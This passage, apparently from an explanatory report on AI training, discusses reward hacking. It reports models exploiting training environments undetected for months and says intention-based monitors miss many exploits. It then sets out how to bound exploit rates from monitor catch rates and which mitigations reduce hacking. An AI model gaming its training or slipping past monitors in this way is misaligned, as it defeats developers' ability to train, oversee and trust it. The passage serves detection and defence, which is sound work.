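But the developer knows only that nobody noticed an exploit. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training before a crash in July 2026 revealed it. Anthropic noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack only late in training, and its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. Monitors that look for stated intentions can also miss exploits, since 28% of exploits had no explicit rationale among the models whose reasoning Thaman could read.

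A developer can allow for missed exploits when estimating how common they might be. If a monitor catches a fraction $d$ of exploits and finds none in $n$ randomly chosen rollouts, the 95% upper bound on the exploit rate is about

$$\frac{3}{nd}$$

For 10,000 rollouts and a monitor that catches half of all exploits, the bound is 0.06%. A run of 2,048,000 rollouts could still contain about 1,200 exploits. Checking every rollout with the same monitor would lower the bound to about 3 in a million. But the developer has to estimate $d$ from known exploits, and the monitor may be worse at catching unfamiliar ones.

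Even a very low bound applies only to the models and prompts in that run. The exploit could be much more common with a stronger model, a harder set of tasks or an agent with new tools. A longer run could also give a different result, since even the order of the tasks can delay hacking. And a model that didn't hack may still be able to. Asking it, or a stronger model, to look for loopholes in the same environments would help show what later training might sample.

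If that search finds a loophole, the developer has reason to fix it even though the last run never used it. In Thaman's tests, measures such as restricting access to files and verifying each step cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%).
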